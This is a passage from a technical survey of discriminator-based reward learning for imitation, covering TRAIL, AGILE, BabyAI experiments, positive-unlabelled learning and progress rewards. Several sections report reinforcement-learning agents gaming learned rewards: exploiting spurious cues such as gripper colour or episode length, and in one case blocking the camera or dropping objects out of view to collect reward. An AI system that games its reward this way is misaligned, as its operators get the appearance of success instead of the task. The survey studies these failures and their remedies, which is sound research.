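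Żołna and colleagues also measured what an agent can learn from a reward based only on the cue. Their "oracle discriminator" gives 1 to every frame from a demonstration and 0 to every frame from the agent, whatever the agent does. On the plain lifting task, agents trained with this reward still earned about half of TRAIL's return. The agent's memory of past experience also contained the demonstrations, with their reward of 1, so the agent could learn that states resembling them were valuable. With the extra blocks, the return was below 5 out of 200. A moderate return in this set-up is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator can tell the agent's good attempts from its bad ones.

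Data augmentation, the random distortion of training images, strongly affected the results. The team changed the images' colours and brightness, cropped and rotated them, added noise and sometimes left out a camera's view. The table gives the approximate best return in the first 12 hours of training. The GAIL results include early stopping of the agent's episodes, one of the two changes that make up TRAIL.

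| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift, extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift, extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, neither TRAIL nor augmentation was enough by itself. GAIL with augmentation reached 30, and TRAIL without augmentation reached only 10. The headline result for TRAIL therefore comes from using it together with augmentation.

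### Constraining sets and early stopping

TRAIL's main change is to penalise the discriminator for correctly classifying examples in which only irrelevant features could reveal the source. Żołna and colleagues call these examples *constraining sets*, one from the demonstrator's setting and one from the agent's. They collected the sets either by running a random policy in both settings, which produces aimless movement with either gripper, or by taking the first 10 frames of every episode, before any progress on the task. Using early frames requires no new data, and the two methods performed similarly on a harder task with both the changed gripper and the extra blocks.

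Write $G$ for the usual GAIL objective on a batch, $s_E$ and $s_A$ for ordinary frames from the expert and the agent, and $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ for frames from the constraining sets. The discriminator maximises

$$G(s_E,s_A)\;-\;\mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)\ge \tfrac12\big]\;G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)$$

The second term trains the discriminator to misclassify the constraining frames, but only while the discriminator classifies at least half of them correctly. The threshold matters because a discriminator that always misclassified them would still be using the cue, with the labels reversed.

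The method's main attraction is that nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance. But it needs frames that show the cue and no sign of the task. Gripper colour and starting positions are visible from the first frame, but some cues, such as jerky movement while lifting, appear only later. Using up to 20 early frames worked well, and performance gradually declined beyond that, perhaps because later frames begin to show the task. The loss also doesn't prevent a discriminator from ignoring the extra blocks in early frames while using them in later ones. This might have happened without augmentation, when the discriminator could have memorised the constraining frames, but the experiments don't show whether it did.

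The second change, *actor early stopping*, keeps successes out of the agent's data. TRAIL restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above its running median for the episode for 10 steps in a row. When an episode ends soon after the agent starts to do well, the finished state appears mostly in demonstrations, so success remains a useful feature for the discriminator. This removes many mislabelled successes, a problem that Żołna, Saharia and colleagues later studied in a gridworld with instructions.

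GAIL with this stopping rule reached human performance on three tasks with one of the arms. Stopping according to the simulator's true reward worked even better, which supports the explanation that successes among the negatives cause harm. A fixed stopping time could also work well, but the best time depended on the task. Early stopping wasn't enough on the more difficult tasks. TRAIL matched the demonstrators on each of four tasks with no planted cue, while GAIL with early stopping did worse on all four and failed completely at insertion.

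### Can general regularisation do the same job?

Żołna and colleagues argue that general-purpose regularisation, which restricts the discriminator without targeting any particular feature, cannot solve this problem. If gripper colour is easier to detect than success, a restricted network will still detect the colour but no longer detect success. The discriminator also must locate blocks to judge a lift, so a restriction can't just remove that ability. They tested spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input. It did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed with the extra blocks.

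The argument against general restrictions on the discriminator is somewhat too strong for memorised cues. One of the TRAIL paper's own baselines used a small discriminator on top of an untrained image network with fixed random weights. With early stopping, it did better than behavioural cloning on the task with extra blocks, though not as well as TRAIL. Random features make it harder to memorise exact positions, but they would probably do little to stop the discriminator from using gripper colour, because Robinson and colleagues found that a linear classifier can read colour from an untrained network.

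*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) uses a more elaborate restriction. Its discriminator first compresses each observation into a noisy code, and training limits how much information the code may contain. Separating two classes perfectly takes 1 bit, so a lower limit keeps the discriminator from separating them perfectly. With a limit of 0.5, an agent trained this way learned to run from a video demonstration, while agents trained with GAIL or a reward based on pixel differences did not. The discriminator's output also depended on coherent patches of the image around the running figure, whereas the pattern for GAIL's discriminator was less structured.

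But Peng and colleagues used only synthetic scenes and planted no cue. A small calculation suggests that a planted cue could crowd out task success. Suppose half the examples are demonstrations, all of them successful. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded then gives 1 bit of information about its source if the agent always fails, but only 0.05 bits once the agent succeeds 90% of the time. A gripper of a different colour gives 1 bit however often the agent succeeds, so it could use up the bottleneck's entire limit of 0.5. The bottleneck restricts how much information the discriminator can use, whether or not that information is relevant to the task. Once the agent usually succeeds, gripper colour is a more efficient use of that limited capacity than task success.

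Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, dealt with a known difference between the expert's environment and the learner's, such as a change of camera angle. They trained a second classifier to tell from the discriminator's internal features which environment an image came from. They then reversed the gradient from this classifier, which changed the features so that it could no longer tell the environments apart. Agents learned three simple simulated tasks from images this way, and did clearly worse on all three without this step.

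The method also needs examples of unskilled behaviour in the expert's environment, which Stadie and colleagues recorded. Without them, the expert's environment would contain only expert behaviour and the learner's only learner behaviour. The two classifiers would then have the same labels, and removing all information about the environment would remove all information about skill. TRAIL's random-policy sets work on the same principle, as they hold the behaviour constant while the appearance differs. When Żołna and colleagues tried domain-invariant features for their manipulation tasks, irrelevant cues remained a problem, possibly because memorised block positions are not a difference between two environments.

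Stadie and colleagues also found that too weak a penalty left the features dependent on the environment, while too strong a penalty destroyed the information needed for an accurate reward. When they changed the camera angle in a pendulum-balancing task, the remaining features contained too little information and learning failed. *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (2025) continues work in this direction.

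In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) looked for a remedy that would not require anyone to identify the difference beforehand. They assume that the data come from several settings, such as different demonstrators, and that a relevant feature predicts the label in the same way in each setting, while a spurious one does not. Their penalty multiplies the discriminator's output by a dummy factor and measures how much the loss in each setting would change if that factor moved away from 1. Any change means that the discriminator relies on its features too heavily or too lightly for the data from that setting.

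With this penalty, two adversarial methods earned higher average returns on all four simulated locomotion tasks with both reinforcement-learning algorithms tested, although the spread between runs was often large. In a simple navigation task, the penalty improved the result in only 16 of 32 combinations of settings, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe the benefit as consistent. They planted no visual cue and left images to future work. A planted gripper colour would also be hard for their approach to detect, because a dark gripper that appears only in demonstrations predicts the label equally well in every setting. The penalty could expose this cue only if the data included demonstrations with different grippers.

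### Recent rewards for robot policies

Newer work reports the same fault. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes discriminators that become perfect very early in training and give every sample from the agent a score of 0, which makes the reward almost constant. The cue can also be in the actions. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a game with a peg and a ball, the expert's speeds stayed within about 0.2 metres per second, while the agent's ranged up to 1.0. The discriminator's score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, so it had learned something relevant, but the range of scores was narrow. The benchmark's developers say that action size alone may have been enough to tell the expert from the agent.

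Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, trained a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, to match recordings of a more capable policy. Their first discriminator received both states and actions. Its accuracy approached 99.8% within a few steps, but the policy's success rate fell from 26.2% before training to 25.4%. Training the discriminator less lowered its accuracy to 70–80% but did not help the policy. Restricting the discriminator's input to the arm's joint positions did not help either until they also raised the policy's learning rate at least fivefold. Success then reached 68.8%, and 76.6% in their best run.

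This is a reason not to blame every failure on shortcuts. Zhu and Wang changed several settings at once, so it is unclear whether the first discriminator would also have worked at the higher learning rate. Their reward formula may have helped too. They use the logit as the reward, so a cue the agent can't control adds a constant and doesn't change the gap between good and bad attempts. This helps only if the network has learned to detect good attempts, and a discriminator that already separates the demonstrator from the agent perfectly gets little training signal to do so.

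Another response is to change what the discriminator compares. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train it to separate the agent's successful episodes from its failed ones. Both sets show the same robot, so gripper colour can't distinguish them. They report that fine-tuning a vision-language-action policy became roughly twice as fast as with the success signal alone. The method requires a label for each episode's outcome. Some cues may remain, since successes will tend to come from later versions of the policy and from easier starting positions. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) likewise learns from policy rollouts and their outcomes, without expert demonstrations.

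*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to an instruction-conditioned version of GAIL. One of its two discriminators receives an image, an instruction and a short sequence of actions. Each negative keeps the image and instruction from a demonstration and replaces only the actions with the policy's. Every image therefore appears in both the demonstrations and the negatives, so the discriminator cannot use gripper colour or block positions to tell them apart. It can still use differences in the actions, as in *KlaskTron-IL*. The design is possible because training uses only recorded data. Once a policy acts for itself, it produces images that no demonstration contains.

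Kondoh and colleagues' second discriminator learns whether the actions suit the instruction. Its negatives have either a mismatched instruction or actions taken from elsewhere in the demonstrations. They report that it tends to overfit and give extreme scores unless the loss also rewards uncertainty. In their ablation, on simulated tests that changed the requested task, average success across four groups of tasks was 25% for plain imitation, 31% without the second discriminator's relabelled examples, and 32% with them. Adding the reward for uncertainty raised success to 36%, and adding pairs with both instruction and actions replaced raised it to 41%. The team treated these pairs as unlabelled because some might be correct. On tests that moved the objects instead, success was 38% both without any of these three additions and with all of them.

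## Experiments that swap the source of negatives in gridworlds

A gridworld is a small simulated room divided into square cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Gridworlds are useful for comparing sources of negatives because the demonstrator and the agent look identical, so a discriminator can't tell them apart by a cue like gripper colour. The simulator can also check whether an attempt fulfilled its instruction, which lets researchers count the reward's mistakes. The discriminators in the two main gridworld studies also receive an instruction, unlike those in most of the experiments on visual cues.

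### The agent's own states as negatives

Bahdanau and colleagues call their system AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples). Its main test world is a five-by-five grid with coloured circles, triangles and squares that the agent can pick up and put down. A formal grammar generates 990 instructions, such as to put a red circle directly above a blue square. The reward model evaluates single images. Its positives come from a fixed collection of images in which an instruction has been fulfilled. Its negatives are the states the agent passes through during 30-step episodes, each paired with the instruction the agent was following.

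The agent can earn reward at every step, so a good agent fulfils the instruction early and then leaves the blocks alone. If it finishes after 10 steps, two-thirds of the states in that episode are successes mislabelled as negatives. In preliminary experiments, the reward model did not learn properly when all of the agent's states were used as negatives.

Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the agent's states by the reward model's own score and discard the highest-scoring ones, which are the most likely to be successes. They call the share they keep the *anticipated negative rate*, $\rho$. With $\rho=25\%$, each update draws 512 states, discards the top 384, and trains on the other 128 together with 128 positives. (The published pseudocode divides by $1-\rho$, but these counts come from dividing by $\rho$.) If the ranking is right, this removes every success from the negatives in the example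 of the agent that finishes after 10 steps. With $\rho=50\%$, a third of the remaining negatives would still be successes.

The agent performed best with $\rho=25\%$, succeeding in 99.5% of episodes, averaged over five runs. The reward model's accuracy also peaked at 99.5%. With larger values, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. The reward model's accuracy followed the same pattern.

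Despite the mislabelled successes, the reward model wrongly withheld reward in fewer than 3% of cases throughout training. This low rate fits the earlier calculation that mislabelled successes alone lower the ideal score for success to $1/(1+s)$, where $s$ is now the share of the agent's states that are successes. This score never falls below AGILE's threshold of 0.5. When $\rho$ was too large, however, false positives increased. At $s=2/3$, the ideal score for success is only 0.6, which is close to the threshold. Other differences between the example images and the agent's states might then be enough to lift some failures over it, though the experiment did not test this.

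Under the discarding rule, the reward model may never learn to reject failures that it scores highly, because they are among the first examples discarded when the agent finds them. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge that a very small $\rho$ may remove the most informative negatives, and they recommend tuning $\rho$ for each task. Tuning it by the agent's success rate requires measuring success, which is easy in a simulator but not in the settings where people most need a learned reward.

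Early false positives did not prevent learning. The false-positive rate was between 20% and 50% during the first 20 million steps, yet agents trained with AGILE learned faster than agents trained by the same algorithm on the true reward. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these mistaken rewards gave the agent easier goals at first. This could only work because the reward model kept training and later stopped giving those rewards. When the researchers also trained the true-reward agents to predict the reward, those agents reached 99.9%.

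The team also tested a frozen reward model, which received no new negatives. When they made red squares immovable, the agent's success on instructions that mentioned a red square dropped from 98% to 52%. Training the agent further against the frozen reward raised its success rate to 69.3%. The reward therefore remained useful when the physics changed, but this was a small change to a familiar grid.

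### Five discriminators in BabyAI

The study by Żołna and colleagues is the closest to a controlled comparison because it varied where the negatives came from, whereas AGILE varied how many of the agent's states served as negatives. They used BabyAI, a gridworld with English sentences made from templates, and kept the agent's architecture, training settings and 48-hour time limit the same.

Three of the tasks have varying instructions. In GoToLocal, the agent must go to an object of a given colour and type. In PickupLoc, the instruction can describe an object by where it was when the episode began, such as in front of the agent. In PutNextLocal, the agent must put one object next to another. The final image can't show whether the agent moved the ball to the key or the key to the ball, so the discriminator takes the whole episode as input, including the actions, and gives a single reward at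 the end.

In the table, "swapped" marks negatives with mismatched instructions. The positives are always expert episodes, paired with their own instructions except in Blank Conditioning, which replaces every instruction with the same blank.

| Discriminator | Negatives | Cues it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAIL | Agent episodes, own instructions | Any trace of who acted |
| Agent episodes, swapped | Agent episodes, other instructions | Any trace of who acted; the named object is absent |
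| Expert episodes, swapped | Expert episodes, other instructions | The named object is absent; no need to check that the task was finished |
| Done Detector | Unfinished expert episodes, own instructions | Length; the final action |
| Blank Conditioning | Agent episodes, blank instruction | Any trace of who acted; the instruction cannot help |

Swapping the instructions on agent episodes removes nearly all the mislabelled successes, but all the negatives still come from the agent and all the positives from the expert. A discriminator could therefore still reach perfect accuracy by recognising the agent, but it can do almost as well by checking whether the episode matches the instruction, however good the agent becomes. In ordinary GAIL, that check becomes less accurate as the agent improves, because the agent's successes are labelled as negatives.

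The Done Detector could learn to rely on the final action. BabyAI agents can end an episode with a "Done" action, and Żołna and colleagues added this action to the end of every demonstration. If the unfinished copies do not also end with it, a discriminator can tell them from the full demonstrations by the last action alone. An agent could then earn the Done Detector's reward by performing "Done" without finishing the task.

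### How often the first image gives a swapped instruction away

Żołna and colleagues don't measure how often a swapped instruction names an object that isn't in the room, but the environment's documentation allows an estimate. Farama's *Go To Local* lists six colours and three types of object, which gives 18 possible instructions. In the documented version with seven distractors, a room contains at most seven of the 17 objects that a swapped instruction could name. At least 10 of the 17, or 59%, are therefore absent.

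A discriminator that only checked whether the named object was present would accept every positive and reject at least 59% of the negatives, for an accuracy of about 79%. To reject the rest, it would also have to check where the agent went. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it, so a single image may not show whether an object is absent, but a whole episode often will.

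The cue is probably stronger in PutNextLocal, where each instruction names two objects. Suppose a room holds eight different objects out of the same 18, and instructions can name any two in either order. Each instruction then has 305 possible substitutes, only 55 of which name two objects that are both in the room. Checking only whether both named objects are present would be 91% accurate.

This study did not test the obvious remedy of choosing substitutes that name objects in the same room. In later work on robots, Kondoh and colleagues choose substitutes that are moderately similar to the original instruction, partly to avoid mismatches that are too easy.

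### Removing the mislabelled successes

To measure the harm done by mislabelled successes, Żołna and colleagues used the simulator's true reward to remove the agent's successful episodes from ordinary GAIL's negatives. They call this *oracle filtering*. The agent never received the true reward. The method is only a diagnostic, since anyone who has the true reward could train on it directly.

For each task, the researchers used the smallest demonstration set with which behavioural cloning succeeded more than 99% of the time. These sets contained 125,000 demonstrations for GoToLocal, 354,000 for PickupLoc and 250,000 for PutNextLocal. The researchers trained with the full set, an eighth of it and a sixty-fourth of it. With a sixty-fourth, oracle filtering raised success from 52.3% to 99.5% on GoToLocal and from 60.4% to 98.2% on PickupLoc. Filtering helped in all nine combinations of task and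 data size.

This is strong evidence that the labels cause much of the problem, because the filter changes nothing else about where the negatives come from. The effect also appears when the instruction is fixed. On GoToRedBall, where the agent is always told to go to a red ball, ordinary GAIL reached 78.5% with the smallest set, and the filtered version reached 99.7%.

The red-ball task has only one instruction, so there is no other instruction to swap in. The team instead trained an agent on GoToLocal with swapped instructions and then tested it on the red-ball task, where it reached 98.9%. If the agent's roughly 2,000 demonstrations were spread evenly over 18 instructions, only about 110 of them showed an agent going to a red ball.

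Żołna and colleagues write that oracle filtering solved every task with an eighth of the demonstrations. Their own results do not bear this out for PutNextLocal, where it fell short of the 99% they require even with the full set:

| Training on PutNextLocal | 3,900 demonstrations | 31,000 | 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 26.8% | 77.9% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary GAIL | 26.9% | 80.8% | 94.9% |
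| Oracle filtering | 66.7% | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Agent episodes, swapped | 91.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| The same with Done Detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| The same with Blank Conditioning instead | 59.4% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Expert episodes, swapped | 91.0% | 97.9% | 53.1% |
| The same with Done Detector | 96.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| The same with Blank Conditioning instead | 37.6% | 83.3% | 78.5% |

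Swapping the instructions on agent episodes beat the oracle filter at every data size, so correct labels can't be the only advantage of swapping. Oracle filtering leaves only failed episodes as negatives, and those may differ from demonstrations in many ways that have little to do with the instruction. Swapped negatives also include episodes in which the agent competently did the wrong task, and a discriminator can reject those only by comparing the episode with the instruction.

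### Why unfinished episodes help

Of these negatives, swapped expert episodes are the most similar to the data a reward model gets from successful robot demonstrations. Every example shows a finished task, and none shows the agent's own behavior. Used alone with all 250,000 PutNextLocal demonstrations, they produced an agent that succeeded 53.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for ordinary GAIL. Adding the Done Detector raised the success rate to 99.6%.

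This fits the earlier example with red and blue blocks, since only the unfinished episodes make completion matter. The Done Detector improved results with swapped expert episodes in all nine combinations of task and data size, and with swapped agent episodes in eight of the nine, usually by less.

An experiment with ordinary GAIL supports the same explanation. Żołna and colleagues trained it on incomplete episodes as well as complete ones, labelling the expert's incomplete episodes as positives. With the full demonstration sets, success fell from 98.7% to 93.6% on GoToLocal, from 98.2% to 95.3% on PickupLoc, and from 94.9% to 85.0% on PutNextLocal. Partial expert episodes thus lowered success when used as positives, though they had raised it as negatives. However, this experiment also changed the agent episodes, because the discriminator received incomplete versions of those too.

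Swapped expert episodes alone did much worse with 250,000 demonstrations than with 31,000, and it is still unknown why more data made things worse. Each result is an average of only three runs, but a single bad run doesn't explain the drop. At least two runs must have scored below 80%, because two runs at 80% would have put the average above the reported 53.1% even if the third had scored zero. Swapped expert episodes alone also did worse than ordinary GAIL on PickupLoc with the two larger demonstration sets.

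Żołna and colleagues say the agent seems to exploit the discriminator in these cases. They infer this from the low success rate and do not report how the learned reward changed. If the agent were exploiting the discriminator, its reward should rise or stay high while its success rate stays low. But the success rate would also be low if the discriminator gave nearly the same score to everything, or if it had memorised its demonstrations and gave low scores to everything new. The simulator provided the true outcome of each attempt, so counting false positives, as in AGILE, could have distinguished these explanations.

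How the Done Detector helped is also somewhat uncertain. The discriminators were separate outputs of one shared network, and the agent received the average of their rewards. Training the network to recognise unfinished episodes could have improved the features that the other output used, even if the Done Detector's reward did little. Giving the agent only one of the two rewards while training both outputs would have tested this.

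### Adding a discriminator that ignores the instruction

Swapped expert episodes contain no agent behaviour. Blank Conditioning addresses this by rewarding the agent for acting like an expert carrying out some instruction, no matter which. Żołna and colleagues hoped this would keep the agent's episodes close to those the main discriminator was trained on.

Using swapped expert episodes with the smallest demonstration set raised success from 72.5% to 88.9% on PickupLoc but lowered it from 91.0% to 37.6% on PutNextLocal. Using swapped agent episodes with the smallest sets lowered success on all three tasks, including from 90.3% to 64.2% on GoToLocal.

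Żołna and colleagues blame mislabelled successes, since this discriminator treats everything the agent does as a negative. That is probably only part of the explanation. An agent that often succeeds produces mislabelled successes however many demonstrations there are, yet with the full sets of demonstrations, the same addition to swapped agent episodes left success above 99% on every task. A small set is also easier to memorise, so the discriminator could reject the agent's good episodes because they were not among those it had memorised, much as happened in the TRAIL experiments with 100 demonstrations of block lifting.

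### Letting the agent end the episode

Without the Done action, every episode runs to the maximum number of steps. Żołna and colleagues tested this with swapped agent episodes, the Done Detector and an eighth of the demonstrations:

| Task | Agent can end the episode | Agent cannot |
|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 99.7% | 63.8% |
| PickupLoc | 99.2% | 47.3% |
| PutNextLocal | 99.6% | 15.9% |

These drops are larger than most of the differences between sources of negatives. Żołna and colleagues point out that shorter episodes let the agent make more attempts in the same number of steps. Ending the episode also brings the agent's data closer to the demonstrations, which stop when the task is done. An agent that can't stop keeps moving after it succeeds, so its episodes are longer than the expert's and it may undo its own work before the reward arrives. The experiment changed all of these at once,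 so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The differences among the better methods are too small to interpret with three runs, but the large differences are hard to attribute to chance. Żołna and colleagues report that variance between runs was almost always below 0.2% on tasks that an agent had solved, but this is little evidence about the runs that failed.

It is harder to know how far the results carry over to robots. With template sentences, two different instructions rarely mean the same thing, so swapping them produces few mislabelled successes. People describe the same task in many ways, so swapping their instructions could produce more. The experiments also use far more demonstrations than most robotics teams could collect, and *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that conclusions from machine-made demonstrations often do not hold for human ones. Its discriminators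 needed more regularisation with human demonstrations, which suggests that these contain more idiosyncrasies that a discriminator can overfit.

### Treating the agent's episodes as unlabelled

Positive-unlabelled learning also addresses mislabelled successes, and it works with a single instruction. Xu and Denil treat the agent's attempts as a mixture in which a share $\eta$ are successes, and estimate the loss on the failures by subtraction. A flexible network can drive this estimate below zero, even though the true loss cannot be negative. When the estimate falls too low, their algorithm takes a training step that raises it.

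Tests of the method outside gridworlds used three simulated tasks without instructions: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking one cube on another. The discriminators took camera images as input, while the policies received object positions directly. Policies trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations, 50 for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking.

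Even plain GAIL came close to the expert on walking, so that task did not distinguish the methods. On lifting, GAIL without regularisation failed from the start. With data augmentation it learned, but the positive-unlabelled version learned faster and ended near the expert's level. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The new method did much better but did not reach the best possible performance.

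Xu and Denil also examined the discriminators for the lifting task. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator classified fewer held-out demonstrations as successes, while its scores for the training demonstrations stayed high. The positive-unlabelled discriminator classified both sets correctly throughout. Both discriminators rejected a held-out set of failures, which is a useful check because a discriminator that accepted everything would also score well on held-out demonstrations.

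Low values of $\eta$ made the discriminator classify everything as a failure, and high values made it classify everything as a success. A value of 0.5 worked best in this task. At the end of training, the discriminator classified about half of the agent's stored experience as successful, which Xu and Denil take as a sign that it was working. But the loss pushes this share towards the assumed $\eta$, so the match is weak evidence that half of that experience was successful.

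They also added a visual cue by giving the irrelevant objects on the table different shapes in the demonstrations and in the agent's world. The positive-unlabelled version again beat GAIL. By the earlier analysis, the subtraction doesn't protect against such a cue, so the improvement may have come from the minimum on the estimated loss. However, one task doesn't show that the method can handle every such cue.

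The same idea helped with a different kind of reward model, trained to predict known reward values from a fixed set of examples. Without any agent data, the model gave high rewards in unfamiliar situations. One policy learned to drop the object where the gripper was out of the camera's view, and another blocked the camera's view of all the cubes. Xu and Denil added a discriminator that switched the reward off in unfamiliar states. Treating all agent experience as negative made the discriminator overfit to the training examples and made the predicted rewards too low. Treating the experience as unlabelled produced policies that did about as well on the lifting task as those trained on the true reward.

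Later evidence from another group is less favourable. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* compared ways of regularising the discriminator across more than 500,000 trained agents. Spectral normalisation was best overall, but the positive-unlabelled loss did better on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. The loss was unusually sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate and worked best with a very low one, so the comparison may understate how well it can do after tuning. An $\eta$ of 0.7 was good on most tasks. Xu and Denil had introduced a minimum on the estimated loss to prevent overfitting, but the version without it did much better on the simulated-hand tasks.

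Żołna and colleagues mention positive-unlabelled learning as a way to deal with mislabelled successes but did not include it in their BabyAI comparison.

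## Experiments on episode length and elapsed time

Demonstrations and failed attempts usually differ in length because a demonstration stops when the task is done, while a failing policy often keeps moving until it reaches a time limit. For example, *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) trained an instruction-conditioned reward on simulated episodes with a median length of 131 frames, then used it to train agents whose episodes could last 500 steps. If a discriminator received such long episodes as negatives, it could recognise many failures by their length alone.

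Truncated negatives, which the Done Detector and RoboReward both use, create the opposite cue because they are shorter than complete episodes. Suppose successful episodes last between 20 and 40 steps, with every length equally likely, and each negative stops at a random point. A rule that labels every episode under 20 steps a failure is right about 85% of the time.

Many newer reward models predict how far a task has advanced instead of whether it succeeded. The usual label for step $t$ of a $T$-step demonstration is $t/T$, the fraction of the time that has passed. Better negatives can balance the lengths of successes and failures, but elapsed time is itself the training target for these models. An agent can also exploit this cue easily, because letting time pass takes no skill.

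### Rewards that prolong or end an episode

Episode length can distort training even if the discriminator ignores it, because a reinforcement-learning agent's rewards are summed over the episode. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that adversarial imitation methods implicitly give zero reward for everything after the episode ends. The common reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so the agent loses reward by finishing, which creates a *survival bias*. The alternative, $\log D$, creates a *termination bias* because it is always negative and the agent avoids further penalties by finishing.

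In their example of survival bias, the demonstrator moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The agent moves to the middle, returns to the start, and then follows the demonstrator's path. The move from start to middle makes up half of the demonstrator's moves and half of the agent's, so the best discriminator gives it $D=1/2$. The move from middle to goal makes up half of the demonstrator's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so it scores 2/3. The move back to the start scores 0 because it never appears in the demonstrations.

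With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69 for the first move, 1.10 for the final move and 0 for the move back. If each later step counts for 1% less than the one before, the totals are:

$$\text{direct: } 0.69 + 0.99(1.10) = 1.78$$

$$\text{detour: } 0.69 + 0 + 0.98(0.69) + 0.97(1.10) = 2.44$$

The agent gets more reward by turning back, even though the discriminator correctly gives that move no reward. To prevent this, the reward for the first move would have to be less than about 2% of the reward for the final move.

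Termination bias is a problem when the task is to keep going, such as walking without falling. If the reward is $\log D$ and a fall ends the episode, an agent that walks exactly like the expert gets $D = 1/2$ at each step and loses 0.69 per step, or 69 over 100 steps before discounting. An agent that falls within 10 steps loses at most 46, even if the discriminator scores each of those steps at 0.01. The reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$ can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early.

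Kostrikov and colleagues tested how strong survival bias can be with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every input. With the positive reward, an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, still reached about a third of the expert's return and did better than behavioural cloning. A good return on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator learned anything. The same reward failed completely on tasks where a simulated arm had to finish quickly, despite 600 human demonstrations.

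To fix this, they let the discriminator learn a reward for the time after an episode ends. They add an artificial *absorbing state*, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves. An extra input is 1 in this state and 0 in all others, and the remaining inputs are 0 in the absorbing state. If demonstrators finish the task, the absorbing state appears in their data and gets rewarded. If the expert never falls, only the agent reaches the absorbing state, so that state gets little reward. In the three-state example, if the absorbing state scores 1/2 and the other rewards stay the same, the direct route earns 69.7 in total and the detour 69.0, so finishing sooner is better. With this change, agents learned the arm tasks from the human demonstrations.

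But the absorbing state is the same however the episode ended. If finishing the task and knocking the object off the table both end an episode, the discriminator has to use the steps before the end to tell them apart.

Some instruction-conditioned systems avoid the problem through their set-up. AGILE's episodes always last 30 steps, so its agent cannot prolong them, and the BabyAI discriminators of Żołna and colleagues give a single reward at the end. Rewards given for progress at every step need more care.

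### Progress labels that follow the clock

Goyal and colleagues first trained their model to classify episodes as related or unrelated to an instruction. They included partial episodes because the reward has to score an agent's behavior before the episode ends. In preliminary tests, this increased the model's error on complete episodes. Partial episodes are hard to classify because the start of an episode may not show which object the robot will use.

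They therefore changed the target to $s\cdot l/L$, where $l$ is the length of the partial episode, $L$ is the full length, and $s$ is 1 for a matching instruction and −1 for a mismatch. A wrong guess early in the episode is now penalized only slightly. However, the size of the target depends only on elapsed time. The model receives about one frame in ten and is not given $L$, but the number of frames provides a good estimate of how far a typical episode has run. An agent's score could therefore rise just by hovering near the right object.

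Goyal and colleagues use the score in a way that limits this harm. They keep the environment's own reward for success and add $\gamma\phi_t-\phi_{t-1}$, where $\phi_t$ is the model's current score and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This method, called *potential-based shaping*, rewards changes in a score. If the score itself were the reward, an agent stuck at 0.9 would receive 0.9 at every step. With shaping and $\gamma=0.99$, it loses 0.009 per step. The agent can still gain when the score rises with time, but it can't collect the same gain repeatedly.

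Goyal and colleagues also guarded against the object-presence cue. When a scene contained several objects, they took the mismatched instruction from a task involving a different object in the scene.

### Rewinding videos in ReWiND

ReWiND also uses elapsed time as its label, but Zhang and colleagues change the videos so that time alone no longer gives the right answer. For an instruction $z$, a matching video $o_{1:T}$ and an unrelated video $o^{\text{other}}_{1:T}$, the basic loss is

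$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},z)^2$$

The first sum makes the predicted progress rise steadily in a matching video, and the second pushes it towards zero throughout a mismatched one. A model can satisfy this loss by checking whether the video fits the instruction and then counting frames.

Rewinding makes counting inaccurate. If the video turns back at a random frame $i$ and runs backwards for a random number of frames $k$, the loss is

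$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rewind}}=\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R([o_{1:i},o_{i-1:i-t}],z)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2$$

For example, if a 16-frame video runs forwards for ten frames and then backwards for four, the target rises to 10/16 and then falls to 6/16. A model that counted frames would predict 14/16 at the end.

Zhang and colleagues rewind 80% of the training videos and give 20% a mismatched instruction, choosing the two groups independently. In 10% of the rewound videos, they reverse only the last three frames, to imitate attempts that nearly succeed. They set these proportions after small early experiments and did not tune them extensively.

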